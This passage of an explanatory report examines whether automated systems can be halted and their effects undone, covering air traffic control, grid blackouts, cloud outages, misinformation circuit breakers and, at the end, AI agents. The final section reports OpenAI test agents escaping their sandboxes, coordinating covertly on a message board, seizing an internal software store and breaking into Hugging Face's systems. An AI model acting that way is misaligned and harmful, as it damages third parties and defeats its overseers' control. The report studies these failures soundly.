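| 12:30 p.m. | 60 |
| 1:00 p.m. | 30 |

The limits did not cover aircraft already in the air or flights from airports outside Europe and neighbouring regions. Staff focused on keeping the data for airborne flights up to date, and the review found no safety incident directly caused by the failure.

Restarting the system was harder than stopping it. The bad plan stayed at the front of a queue, so whenever engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. After four hours they called the manufacturer, whose staff worked out that the plan had to be moved to another queue. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and the last limits ended at 6:03 p.m.

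An exchange can void one bad trade and leave the rest alone. The flight software could not set aside one bad flight plan because the manufacturer had dropped the check for this when it rewrote the software in 2021. In later tests, the 2018 version sent the bad plan to a person and kept processing the others.

### What money could not return

The stop was a success by air safety standards, but it affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom were on cancelled flights. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Airlines bore about £65 million of that, while NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, equal to roughly 2% of the total cost. Airlines owed passengers another flight, food and a hotel, but not the fixed compensation that UK law provides for many other delays, because the regulator treated the failure as outside the airlines'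 control.

Aircraft seats, like shares, are interchangeable to some extent. Any seat home on the same day would have roughly made up for the disruption for most passengers. But it was one of the busiest days of the year and other flights filled quickly, so some people did not get home until the following weekend. The buyers of J-Com shares in Tokyo faced a similar shortage, but they had wanted the shares only for the money, so cash could compensate them in a way it could not compensate a family that missed a wedding.

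The reviewers tried to measure this kind of harm but could not, because airlines refused to share passenger lists for a survey. A research agency interviewed 42 people instead. The review describes one disabled passenger who was refused a wheelchair at the airport in Portugal, got home in considerable pain, and had not fully recovered several months later. In its interim report, quoted in Newswav's *Air traffic control engineers were working from home during meltdown* (2024), the panel judged the stress and anxiety "at least as serious" as the financial cost to passengers.

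### An invented example with chilled parcels

The UK failure had little effect on cargo because most cargo flights operate at night. The following freight example and all its figures are invented.

A delivery company uses a machine-learning model to choose a depot for each chilled parcel. One morning a fault makes the model choose the wrong depot for every parcel. The warehouse sends out 5,000 parcels an hour, so 10,000 go to the wrong depots in two hours. Most contain food, and 400 contain medicine.

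A simple program could compare each chosen depot with the one nearest the customer's address, and stop the sorting line if too many differed. It would use distance to decide when to halt, as an exchange uses price. The table compares a halt after 30 minutes with no halt.

| | No halt | Halt after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels sent to the wrong depot | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Food parcels forwarded in time, at $5 each | 6,000 | 1,500 |
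| Food parcels spoiled, at $40 each | 3,600 | 900 |
| Medicine parcels delayed | 400 | 100 |
| Patients who miss a dose | 8 | 2 |
| Cost of forwarding food and refunding spoiled food | $174,000 | $43,500 |

The halt prevents three-quarters of the damage, provided the parcels still in the warehouse stay cold. If the cold room has space for 4,000 parcels and 5,000 new ones arrive each hour, it fills in 48 minutes. By then the staff need another way to sort, such as a printed list of postcodes, or the halt will start spoiling food too.

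Some of the parcels already on the road can come back. Food that is still cold can go out on another trip, and a refund lets a customer buy another dinner. But for patients, a replacement dose the next day does not make up for the one they missed, and it cannot undo an overnight hospital admission.

Parcel prices are a poor way to rank these harms, because the price of a medicine reflects the cost of replacing it and leaves out the harm to a patient who goes without it. Suppose the company has one spare lorry, which can save either 1,000 food parcels worth $40,000 or the eight most urgent medicine parcels, worth $800 at $100 each. Ranking by price would send the lorry to the food, and hardly anyone would think that right.

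Governments put money values on lost time and injury, for instance when they decide whether a safer road is worth building, and courts award damages to injured people. These figures help with planning and paying bills, but officials and judges choose them, and they vary by country. Unlike a trader on an exchange, the pedestrian under the Cruise car had not agreed to any rules in advance, and no payment could undo the injuries.

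## Can automated power and cloud systems be halted and put right?

An electricity grid is more like a share market than a taxi fleet is, because everything connected to the grid shares one frequency. Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, which is 50 (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. It is almost identical at every socket from Portugal to Poland. When people use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and when supply exceeds demand, it rises.

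A grid operator can tell from the frequency that the grid is short of power without knowing which plant has failed, much as an exchange can spot a bad price without knowing what caused it. Grid operators also decide in advance what will happen at each frequency level.

### Load shedding, step by step

If the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect some users to bring demand back down to supply. This is called load shedding. A relay is a switch that acts when a measurement passes a set value, so the process needs neither machine learning nor anyone's consent. Spain's grid operator set out the Spanish steps in Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025):

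1. At 49.5 Hz, relays disconnect pumps that push water uphill into reservoirs to store energy. On the day of the blackout this removed about 2,000 megawatts (MW) of demand.
2. At 49.3 Hz, they disconnect more pumps, which removed another 588 MW that day.
3. From 49 Hz, they disconnect industrial customers on the high-voltage grid and blocks of customers on local networks.

Suppose the grid suddenly loses 3,000 MW of generation and nothing else can replace it. The first step cuts the shortfall to 1,000 MW, so the frequency falls about a third as fast. The second cuts the shortfall to 412 MW, so at 49 Hz the relays have to disconnect only about that much customer demand to stop the fall.

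The pumps are shut off first because stopping them is close to a safe stop. The water stays where it is, and the pumps can start again later. Cutting power to a street is worse because someone there may depend on a lift or a breathing machine.

The method worked in Spain and Portugal on 24 July 2021, when the two countries lost their connection to the rest of the European grid for about an hour. According to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, the automatic defences worked properly. Some customers lost power, but the grid suffered no major damage.

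### Why nobody can pause a grid

A power grid can't be paused the way an order book can, because supply and demand must balance at every moment. Load shedding cuts power to some users so that the others can keep it. Cutting power to everyone would be a blackout, which the relays are meant to prevent.

An outage also cannot be undone. People use electricity at the moment a plant generates it, so there is no settlement period in which to cancel what has happened. A supplier can correct a bill or pay compensation for a lost hour of power, but it cannot supply that hour afterwards. A bakery whose ovens went cold at 5 a.m. has little use for extra power at noon.

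### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. EU rules required an investigation. The 49-member panel included staff from grid operators and regulators across Europe, and its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian operators unaffected by the blackout, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

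The problem was voltage, which can be thought of as electrical pressure. Unlike frequency, voltage varies across the grid, so no single number describes it. Operators control it partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage was. A plant absorbed less when it cut its output and nothing when it disconnected, and either change raised the voltage. Near Granada, a transformer carrying 355 MW from power plants disconnected while those plants were absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The local voltage rose from below 418 kilovolts (kV) to 424 kV. Higher voltage then caused other plants to disconnect to protect their equipment.

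ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the panel's press briefing, gives the main steps, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds the last one.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
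| 12:33:21 | Relays cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Load shedding helps only with the kind of fault it was built to correct. The relays worked as designed, but the grid still collapsed. They cut off users because the frequency was falling, while the plants were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. Red Eléctrica explained that cutting off users raises the voltage further, so load shedding made the overvoltage worse.

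People had even less chance of stopping the cascade, which took 27 seconds from the first disconnection in the table. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when swings in the flow of power across the grid had made the voltage too low. By 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Staff had also asked a gas plant in the south to help control the voltage, but it would have needed an hour and a half to start up.

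Red Eléctrica mostly blamed the power plants, saying that large conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and that several plants had disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. The panel found similar faults, but it also listed the manual reactors, which are on the operator's side of the system, and Spain's unusually wide voltage range. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines at or below 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that same voltage, which left no margin. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

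Relays automatically cut the lines to France, which kept the collapse from spreading, and the rest of Europe was barely affected. However, a separate direct-current line had a fixed setting and kept exporting 1,000 MW to France for a few more seconds, while Spain was severely short of power.

The grid took much longer to restart than to collapse. A power plant usually needs some electricity to start, so engineers had to begin with the few plants that can start without it and with power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., according to Power Magazine.

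heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reported that at least seven people died from indirect effects of the blackout, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators.

The panel recommends switching reactors automatically, making wind and solar plants respond to voltage, and updating the automatic defences to react to fast voltage changes. It also recommends that load shedding take account of rooftop solar panels, because cutting off a suburb on a sunny day can remove more supply than demand. Its simulations indicated that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

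### Data centres that left together

A grid can also lose demand too quickly. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia disappeared from the grid. The main account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

It started when a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's protection cut it off within 42 milliseconds. Because many short circuits clear by themselves, the system then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so each attempt that met it caused another brief dip in voltage. The area had six dips in 82 seconds.

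Data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip. Many also had a control that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

Each of these safeguards makes sense on its own. Switching a line back on restores power quickly after most faults, and disconnecting from an unreliable supply protects the computers. Together they removed about as much demand as a large power station could supply. The data centres' controls were following fixed rules for their owners' benefit, much like the market makers' programs on 6 May 2010. The grid's operators had not requested or expected the disconnection.

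The grid recovered this time. Too little demand pushed the frequency up to 60.047 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Operators disconnected equipment that was raising the voltage. NERC warned that reconnecting so much demand at once could also cause problems.

A larger version followed on 22 July 2026. A line failed in Northern Virginia and protective equipment correctly disconnected it, but 2,970 MW of data-centre demand also dropped off the grid. That raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. Total demand on its system fell by about 3,800 MW, its largest event of this kind. Operators told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by a PJM engineering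 manager, attributes the loss to the way data centres respond to voltage dips.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault that the protection had cleared normally. But they had broken no NERC standard, because NERC's standards do not yet apply to them. Six days before the event, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write standards for them by the end of 2026. PJM expects the requirement that data centres stay connected through brief dips to come in 2027.

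Until then, grid operators can impose a halt on users, but no rule prevents these users from disconnecting. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants, which also disconnected during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

### Going back to an earlier version

Unlike a power grid, software can be copied exactly, so engineers can keep old versions and restore the previous one if a new one fails. This is called a rollback. Three large outages show how much a rollback repairs.

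CrowdStrike sells security software that runs at the deepest level of Windows, the kernel, so that it can monitor the rest of the computer. A program that fails there can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that was meant to help the software detect new kinds of attack. The file made the software read memory outside the area it was supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

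CrowdStrike put a good version in place at 05:27, 78 minutes after the bad one. It told customers in *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that computers coming online after that time were safe. But more than eight million had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many could not stay running long enough to download the good file, so someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand.

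CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with the company by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still awaiting repair on 24 July must have been higher than the overall shortfall of less than 3%.

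If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of eight million. But delaying security updates is risky. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that firms must install security fixes quickly because attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs. She also cited the CrowdStrike update as a case where updating caused the disruption.

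### Switching off the automation at Amazon

The Amazon outage of October 2025 was caused by a fault in software that maintained other software. DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon sells to its cloud customers and uses itself. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Amazon kept DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date with two automated programs, one to plan the changes and the other to apply them. The programs had a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. On 19 October, this fault left the entry for the Northern Virginia region empty, and the automation could not repair it.

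*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the disruption spread. The database errors lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until 2:40 a.m. Almost three hours after they ended, the load balancers, which share incoming traffic among many servers and drop any server that seems unhealthy, also began to fail. Those faults continued until 2:09 p.m.

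Much of the damage came from automation meant to let the system repair itself. Engineers had to stop some of that automation to recover, according to Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem*. Amazon then switched off the two DNS programs worldwide, although the failure had been in one region, and said they would stay off until it had fixed the race condition.

Turning the programs off was close to a safe stop, because the existing entries stay in the address book and staff can change them by hand. Amazon owned the programs, so it needed nobody else's agreement.

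As one of its repairs, Amazon plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, according to the company's statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). The limit would work something like a price band. If half the servers look unhealthy within a minute, the health check may well be wrong, in which case removing them all would take working servers offline and cause an outage.

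### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. Part of the network uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. The model relies on a regularly updated file that lists its features, which are the characteristics of a visit it uses to make this estimate.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file that listed features for a machine learning model, doubling the file's size, according to Cloudflare (2025). Cloudflare's network copied the file to all its machines, where the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit. Visitors to many websites saw only an error page. The model itself made no bad decision, and the same fault could have occurred with any file that a program loads automatically.

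Cloudflare staff at first suspected an attack, as chief executive Matthew Prince acknowledged in a passage quoted in *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. After finding the cause, they stopped the oversized file from spreading and replaced it with an earlier one. Unlike a trading halt, a rollback needs at least a good guess about the cause, and Knight Capital guessed wrong in 2012.

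### What depended on the software

In each of these outages, recovery continued after engineers had dealt with the main fault. The Cloudflare times come from Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), a summary of the company's account.

| Outage | Main fault over after | Normal service back after |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 1 hour 18 minutes | Almost 11 days, for about 99% of machines |
| Amazon | 2 hours 52 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
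| Cloudflare | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |

Even the last column covers only computers. While CrowdStrike's customers were repairing their computers, television stations went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. A rollback does not undo a missed flight or the weeks a patient may wait for another appointment.

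Data is harder to restore than programs, because other people keep adding to it. Suppose a bad update makes an online shop sell a £100 coat for £10, and in one hour the shop takes 300 orders for the coat and 5,000 for other things. Engineers can restore the old program in a minute, but restoring the order records from an hour earlier would erase the 5,000 good orders along with the 300 bad ones. So somebody has to pick out the 300, as an exchange picks out bad trades. If 200 coats have already been delivered, the shop must persuade the buyers to return them or lose £18,000.

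Customers also make changes while they wait for service to return. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had relied on Cloudflare, about whether anyone had changed how traffic reached their website, moved work to personal devices, or set up new accounts "just for now", and whether they planned to reverse those changes. A company that bypassed Cloudflare to get its website back may also have lost its protection against attacks, which Cloudflare's rollback would not have restored.

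Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies themselves. AWS promises to publish a summary after an outage with broad and significant effects on customers, but Amazon writes it. These accounts did not come from a body like the Iberian panel, which had leaders from unaffected firms and a duty under EU law to find the causes.

Breeden suggested that banks might need better ways to keep operating while a system is down. They could have a completely separate backup, since one that runs the same software can fail in the same way, as the backup for Britain's air traffic system did in 2023. They could also be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch, or arrange for one bank to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks did in 2022.

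## Can information spread by automated systems be stopped and recalled?

A company can roll back a bad file because it controls, or can at least reach, the machines that hold it. A social media company can stop showing a false post on its own service, but it can't remove the copies in screenshots and other apps, or erase the post from readers' memories.

Most large platforms choose what to show with recommendation systems, machine-learning models that predict which posts each user will react to. A company can quickly make its system leave out a post without asking anyone, much as the CME could pause trading in the E-mini. But other platforms can keep showing the post, as other exchanges kept trading a share when the NYSE slowed trading in it. There is also no equivalent for claims of the consolidated tape, which combines trade reports from all the exchanges, so nobody can see how fast a claim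 is spreading across all platforms.

In practice, removal often comes late. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) studied Facebook posts removed around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and estimated how much engagement (such as comments and shares) they would have received if they had stayed up. During the study's baseline period, the posts had already received over three-quarters of that engagement when they came down. Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts had gone viral, but they accounted for more than 40% of the engagement that removal prevented, and they stayed up longer than the rest.

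Many platforms also use machine learning to remove posts. They can restore a post that a model removed by mistake, but the author does not regain the audience lost in the meantime. If a model deletes a notice on Thursday about a blood drive that Saturday, and staff restore it on Monday, it is too late to bring in donors.

### A circuit breaker for posts

In February 2020 Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, proposed "virality disruptors" in *Digital Information Fidelity and Friction*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Platforms would have to interrupt any message whose circulation passed a threshold, and people would then check it against the law and the platform's standards. She compared this with the stock market's circuit breakers, which the NYSE justified as giving investors time to take in new information.

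The idea became known as the virality circuit breaker. Simpson and Conner (2020), in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*, worked out a version for posts about the pandemic:

1. The platform looks for fast-spreading posts that resemble claims fact-checkers have already rejected, or that come from accounts and groups known for such claims.
2. It stops recommending those posts in feeds and lists of trending topics.
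3. Users can still share them, but see a warning that the post is spreading rapidly and nobody has checked it.
4. The posts go to the front of the queue for review.

This stops the platform from promoting a post, but people can still pass it to each other. Simpson and Conner acknowledged that the warning might make users doubt true posts or give up on working out what is true.

Facebook was reportedly piloting a circuit breaker that August, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, which Goodman co-wrote. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law reported that Senator Chris Coons later asked witnesses about her proposal at a hearing. In 2022 two senators introduced the NUDGE Act, which would have added friction to slow viral posts. Goodman (2022) thought that part promising in *Assessing the NUDGE Act*,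 but the bill did not become law.

### What the modelling found

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed estimate of what a breaker could do. The researchers collected Twitter posts about false or misleading claims during the 2020 US election, picked out 454 bursts of activity totaling about 10.5 million posts, and fitted a model to each burst in five-minute steps.

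The model's central quantity is virality, the attention a topic is getting. Two relationships drive it:

- Virality = what remains of the previous virality + the logarithm of the combined followers of the accounts that have just posted
- Expected posts in the next step = e^(α + β × virality)

Here α sets the background rate of posting and β sets how strongly attention leads to more posts. To simulate a breaker, Bak-Coleman and colleagues multiplied virality by 0.9 at every step after a chosen delay. The table compares this breaker with other measures, each applied to all 454 bursts.

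| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Cut every account's followers by 10% from the start | 26.4% |

The third row shows a large gain, but it also represents a large intervention, because virality is on a logarithmic scale. If the first accounts to post have 22,000 followers between them, virality starts at about 10. Lowering it by 10%, to 9, is equivalent to cutting those followers to about 8,100, a reduction of 63%. The last row, which represents prompts to think before sharing, cuts the audience itself by 10%. This intervention achieved much less, although it began four hours earlier.

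The simulated breaker also starts after a fixed time, by which somebody must have recognised the false claim, whereas the proposed breakers would start at a set level of circulation. Most of the benefit disappeared if platforms acted on only a fifth of the bursts, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues expected effective breakers to need large teams working quickly. They got better results by combining modest measures. Breakers on 5% of content, together with some removals, prompts and account bans, cut posts by 53.3%.

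The model covers only Twitter and leaves out who follows whom. The researchers also excluded bursts that the model fitted badly and the claims about Dominion voting machines, which people discussed heavily for long periods. They found posts through search terms, so their totals probably include people disputing the claims. They could not test the result because that would have required Twitter to change its rules for millions of users.

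A second model suggests that a circuit breaker has to trip early. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) simulated a cap on engagement with anti-vaccine posts that only a moderator could lift. A cap of 100 engagements per post produced a lasting reduction, while caps of 500 and 1,000 did not. A cap that low would also catch many harmless posts, which moderators would have to check.

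### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, because the app encrypts them from sender to receiver, but it can still limit forwarding with a simple rule that needs no machine learning. In July 2018 it began testing a limit of 20 chats at once worldwide and five in India, Fortune (2018) reported. It later reduced the limit to five everywhere. In April 2020 it limited forwarding of messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

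WhatsApp said the earlier limits had cut forwarding by 25% worldwide. After the 2020 change, the company told reporters that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%, according to 9to5Google (2020). Both are the company's own before-and-after figures. They include jokes and useful advice as well as lies, and exclude text that people copied into new messages.

de Freitas Melo, Coimbra Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested earlier limits by simulation. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linked any two groups that had a member in common, and let a message spread through the network like an infection. Limits on forwarding slowed it at least tenfold. But a sufficiently viral message still reached nearly everyone, because a group could have 256 members, so five forwards could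 put it in front of 1,280 people.

They suggested using the delay to quarantine suspect messages before most people had seen them. WhatsApp would need a way to identify those messages, whereas limiting forwarding does not require one.

### An experiment on Facebook

The closest thing to a live test is *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). During the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Facebook to remove all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting US users for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news. The researchers detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

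The experiment changed the feeds of only some users, whereas a circuit breaker would slow particular posts for everyone. Those users could still hear the same claims from friends whose feeds had not changed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes this as a general problem with experiments on live networks, because the effects spread beyond the people whom researchers treat. A test that avoided this problem would probably have to cover whole regions. *The case against efficiency* (February 2026) was still proposing experiments on friction, although it cites some that companies have run.

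### Fast is not the same as harmful

The number of shares is a common measure of how fast a post spreads. A program can count shares without understanding the post and compare the count with what the account usually gets, as an exchange compares a trade with a reference price. If an account's posts normally get 50 shares an hour and one gets 5,000, that post is spreading unusually fast.

The number of times a post is shared does not measure its harm. Suppose a cat video gets two million shares, while a false rumour that a town's insulin is contaminated gets 300. A circuit breaker set at 10,000 shares would stop the video and miss the rumour, even if the rumour led 20 people to skip their insulin. An accurate flood warning may also spread unusually fast, just as a correct price can be surprising.

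Exchanges can cancel a trade because their members have accepted a numerical rule for "clearly erroneous", but no comparable body has an accepted rule for "clearly false". Some claims, such as that vote totals are statistically odd, take a long time to check because checking them requires a statistician and the data. Official sources can also be wrong. In early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised the public against masks and then reversed its advice. A circuit breaker that relied on the original advice would have slowed the spread of claims that turned out to be right.

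Platforms have no common standard of their own either. Simpson and Conner cite a Reuters Institute study of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. 59% of those on Twitter were still up, as were 27% of those on YouTube. On Facebook, 24% were still up without a warning label.

### The free-expression objection

Critics object that a circuit breaker restricts speech before anyone has shown the speech to be false or unlawful. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* argues that many proposed laws on recommendation systems endanger the free internet and raise serious concerns under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. Frischmann and Benesch, who favour more friction online, also call the First Amendment a major obstacle to regulating how companies design their services.

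Goodman replies that posts can be slowed without anyone judging whether they are true. A law that set the same threshold for every post, whatever its subject or opinion, would be neutral about content. She thinks such friction may be one of the very few forms of regulation that fit the American tradition of free speech. The German Marshall Fund's *Protecting Democracy and Public Health from Online Disinformation* likewise supports circuit breakers because they give platforms time to act without making government or industry the "truth police".

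The reply works only for the pause, because reviewers must judge a post's content to decide whether it may spread again. Simpson and Conner's version involves judging content even earlier, since only posts that resemble known falsehoods trigger it. A purely neutral breaker would lift the pause after a fixed time, as an exchange does, but a false post would then resume spreading unless users had decided not to share it.

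The pause is not always safe, either. Delaying a celebrity rumour for two hours does little harm, but delaying an evacuation order or a video of police violence could do a lot. Opponents of a campaign could also trigger the pause just before a vote by sharing the campaign's post in large numbers. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, focuses on measures aimed at individuals, such as prompts and corrections, partly because they affect free expression less.

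### Text written by AI

AI-generated text makes a circuit breaker based on share counts easier to evade. Someone could ask a language model for 1,000 different wordings of one false claim. If each gets 100 shares, the claim gets 100,000 shares, but no single post comes near a limit of 10,000. The platform would have to recognise that all the posts make the same claim, which requires judging their content.

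The company that runs the model can block an account or switch the model off, but that does not recall text people have already copied. Pasted text usually carries no reliable record of its origin, whereas every trade can be traced to a member of the exchange. Goodman's essay discusses a proposed US law requiring permanent marks on faked video and audio. Such marks help only if everyone uses them and nobody can remove them, and she considered both unlikely.

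Programs also read what other programs and people have written. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena showed that release to three current language models acting as traders, and all three sold their whole holding. An AI agent with wider access might respond to a false message by changing data in other organisations' systems.

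### Prices recover faster than beliefs

Share prices can recover quickly from a false report. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the report was false.

On 7 April 2025 a false headline sent prices up instead of down. It reported that a White House adviser had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of several percent to a gain of more than 3%, then lost the gain within minutes of a White House denial. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, so a reviewer who had marked the claim as false would have needed to revisit it almost immediately.

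Prices recovered because people could profit from correcting them. Anyone who knew in 2013 that the White House was intact could buy shares cheaply, and each purchase pushed the price back up. People who had already sold could not undo their trades, because a 1% move was far too small for exchanges to cancel them.

Nobody makes a profit by correcting a belief, and a correction may not remove the belief's influence. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published experiments in which people read messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders. Some readers learned that the closet had been empty, either immediately or later in the story.

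When asked about the fire, for instance why there was so much smoke, readers who had seen the correction still relied on the paint and gas in their answers. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one. Giving readers another explanation for the fire did help.

This was a laboratory study of an invented event in which the readers had no stake. Simpson and Conner cite research in which corrections sharply reduced belief in false claims, and they want platforms to notify everyone who has interacted with a harmful post. But if people let go of a false explanation more easily when they have a true one, a platform may have little to offer in the first hours of an emergency, when the true explanation may not yet be known.

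## Can AI agents acting in many organisations' systems be halted, and their actions undone?

An AI agent can change files, send messages and spend money in systems that belong to many different organisations. Somebody has to notice what it is doing before anyone can halt it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took nine days to connect its own agents with an attack on another company. The Australian government learned of a June intrusion by an OpenAI agent after twelve weeks. By comparison, the CME paused trading in the E-mini within about a second of the sharpest fall on 6 May 2010.

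### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in closed test environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Agents got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data sets.

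Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

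Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the tests; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop them |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, and took it offline |
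| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began blocking the tests from running at all |

OpenAI had an alarm on 27 June, but no rule required a stop in response. Knight Capital had the same problem in 2012, when staff could see a position far above its limit while the program kept trading. Halting OpenAI's tests would have carried little risk, since nobody outside the company relied on them.

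A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched after 7 July. The decision to restart mattered more. Those leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using one in May. They closed the weakness they had found and resumed within two days, and on 8 July agents found a new way to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

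It isn't clear that any halt ended the attack. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face was also responding to the intrusion that week.

The tests gave agents little reason to stop by themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible. An agent can stop easily if it can report "I cannot do this" without being marked down, but these agents rarely gave up, and they tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

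Agents on the message board also asked one another to wait. Some did, while others kept working. These requests were coordination among participants and had no more force than a market maker's decision to pull back from trading in 2010.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

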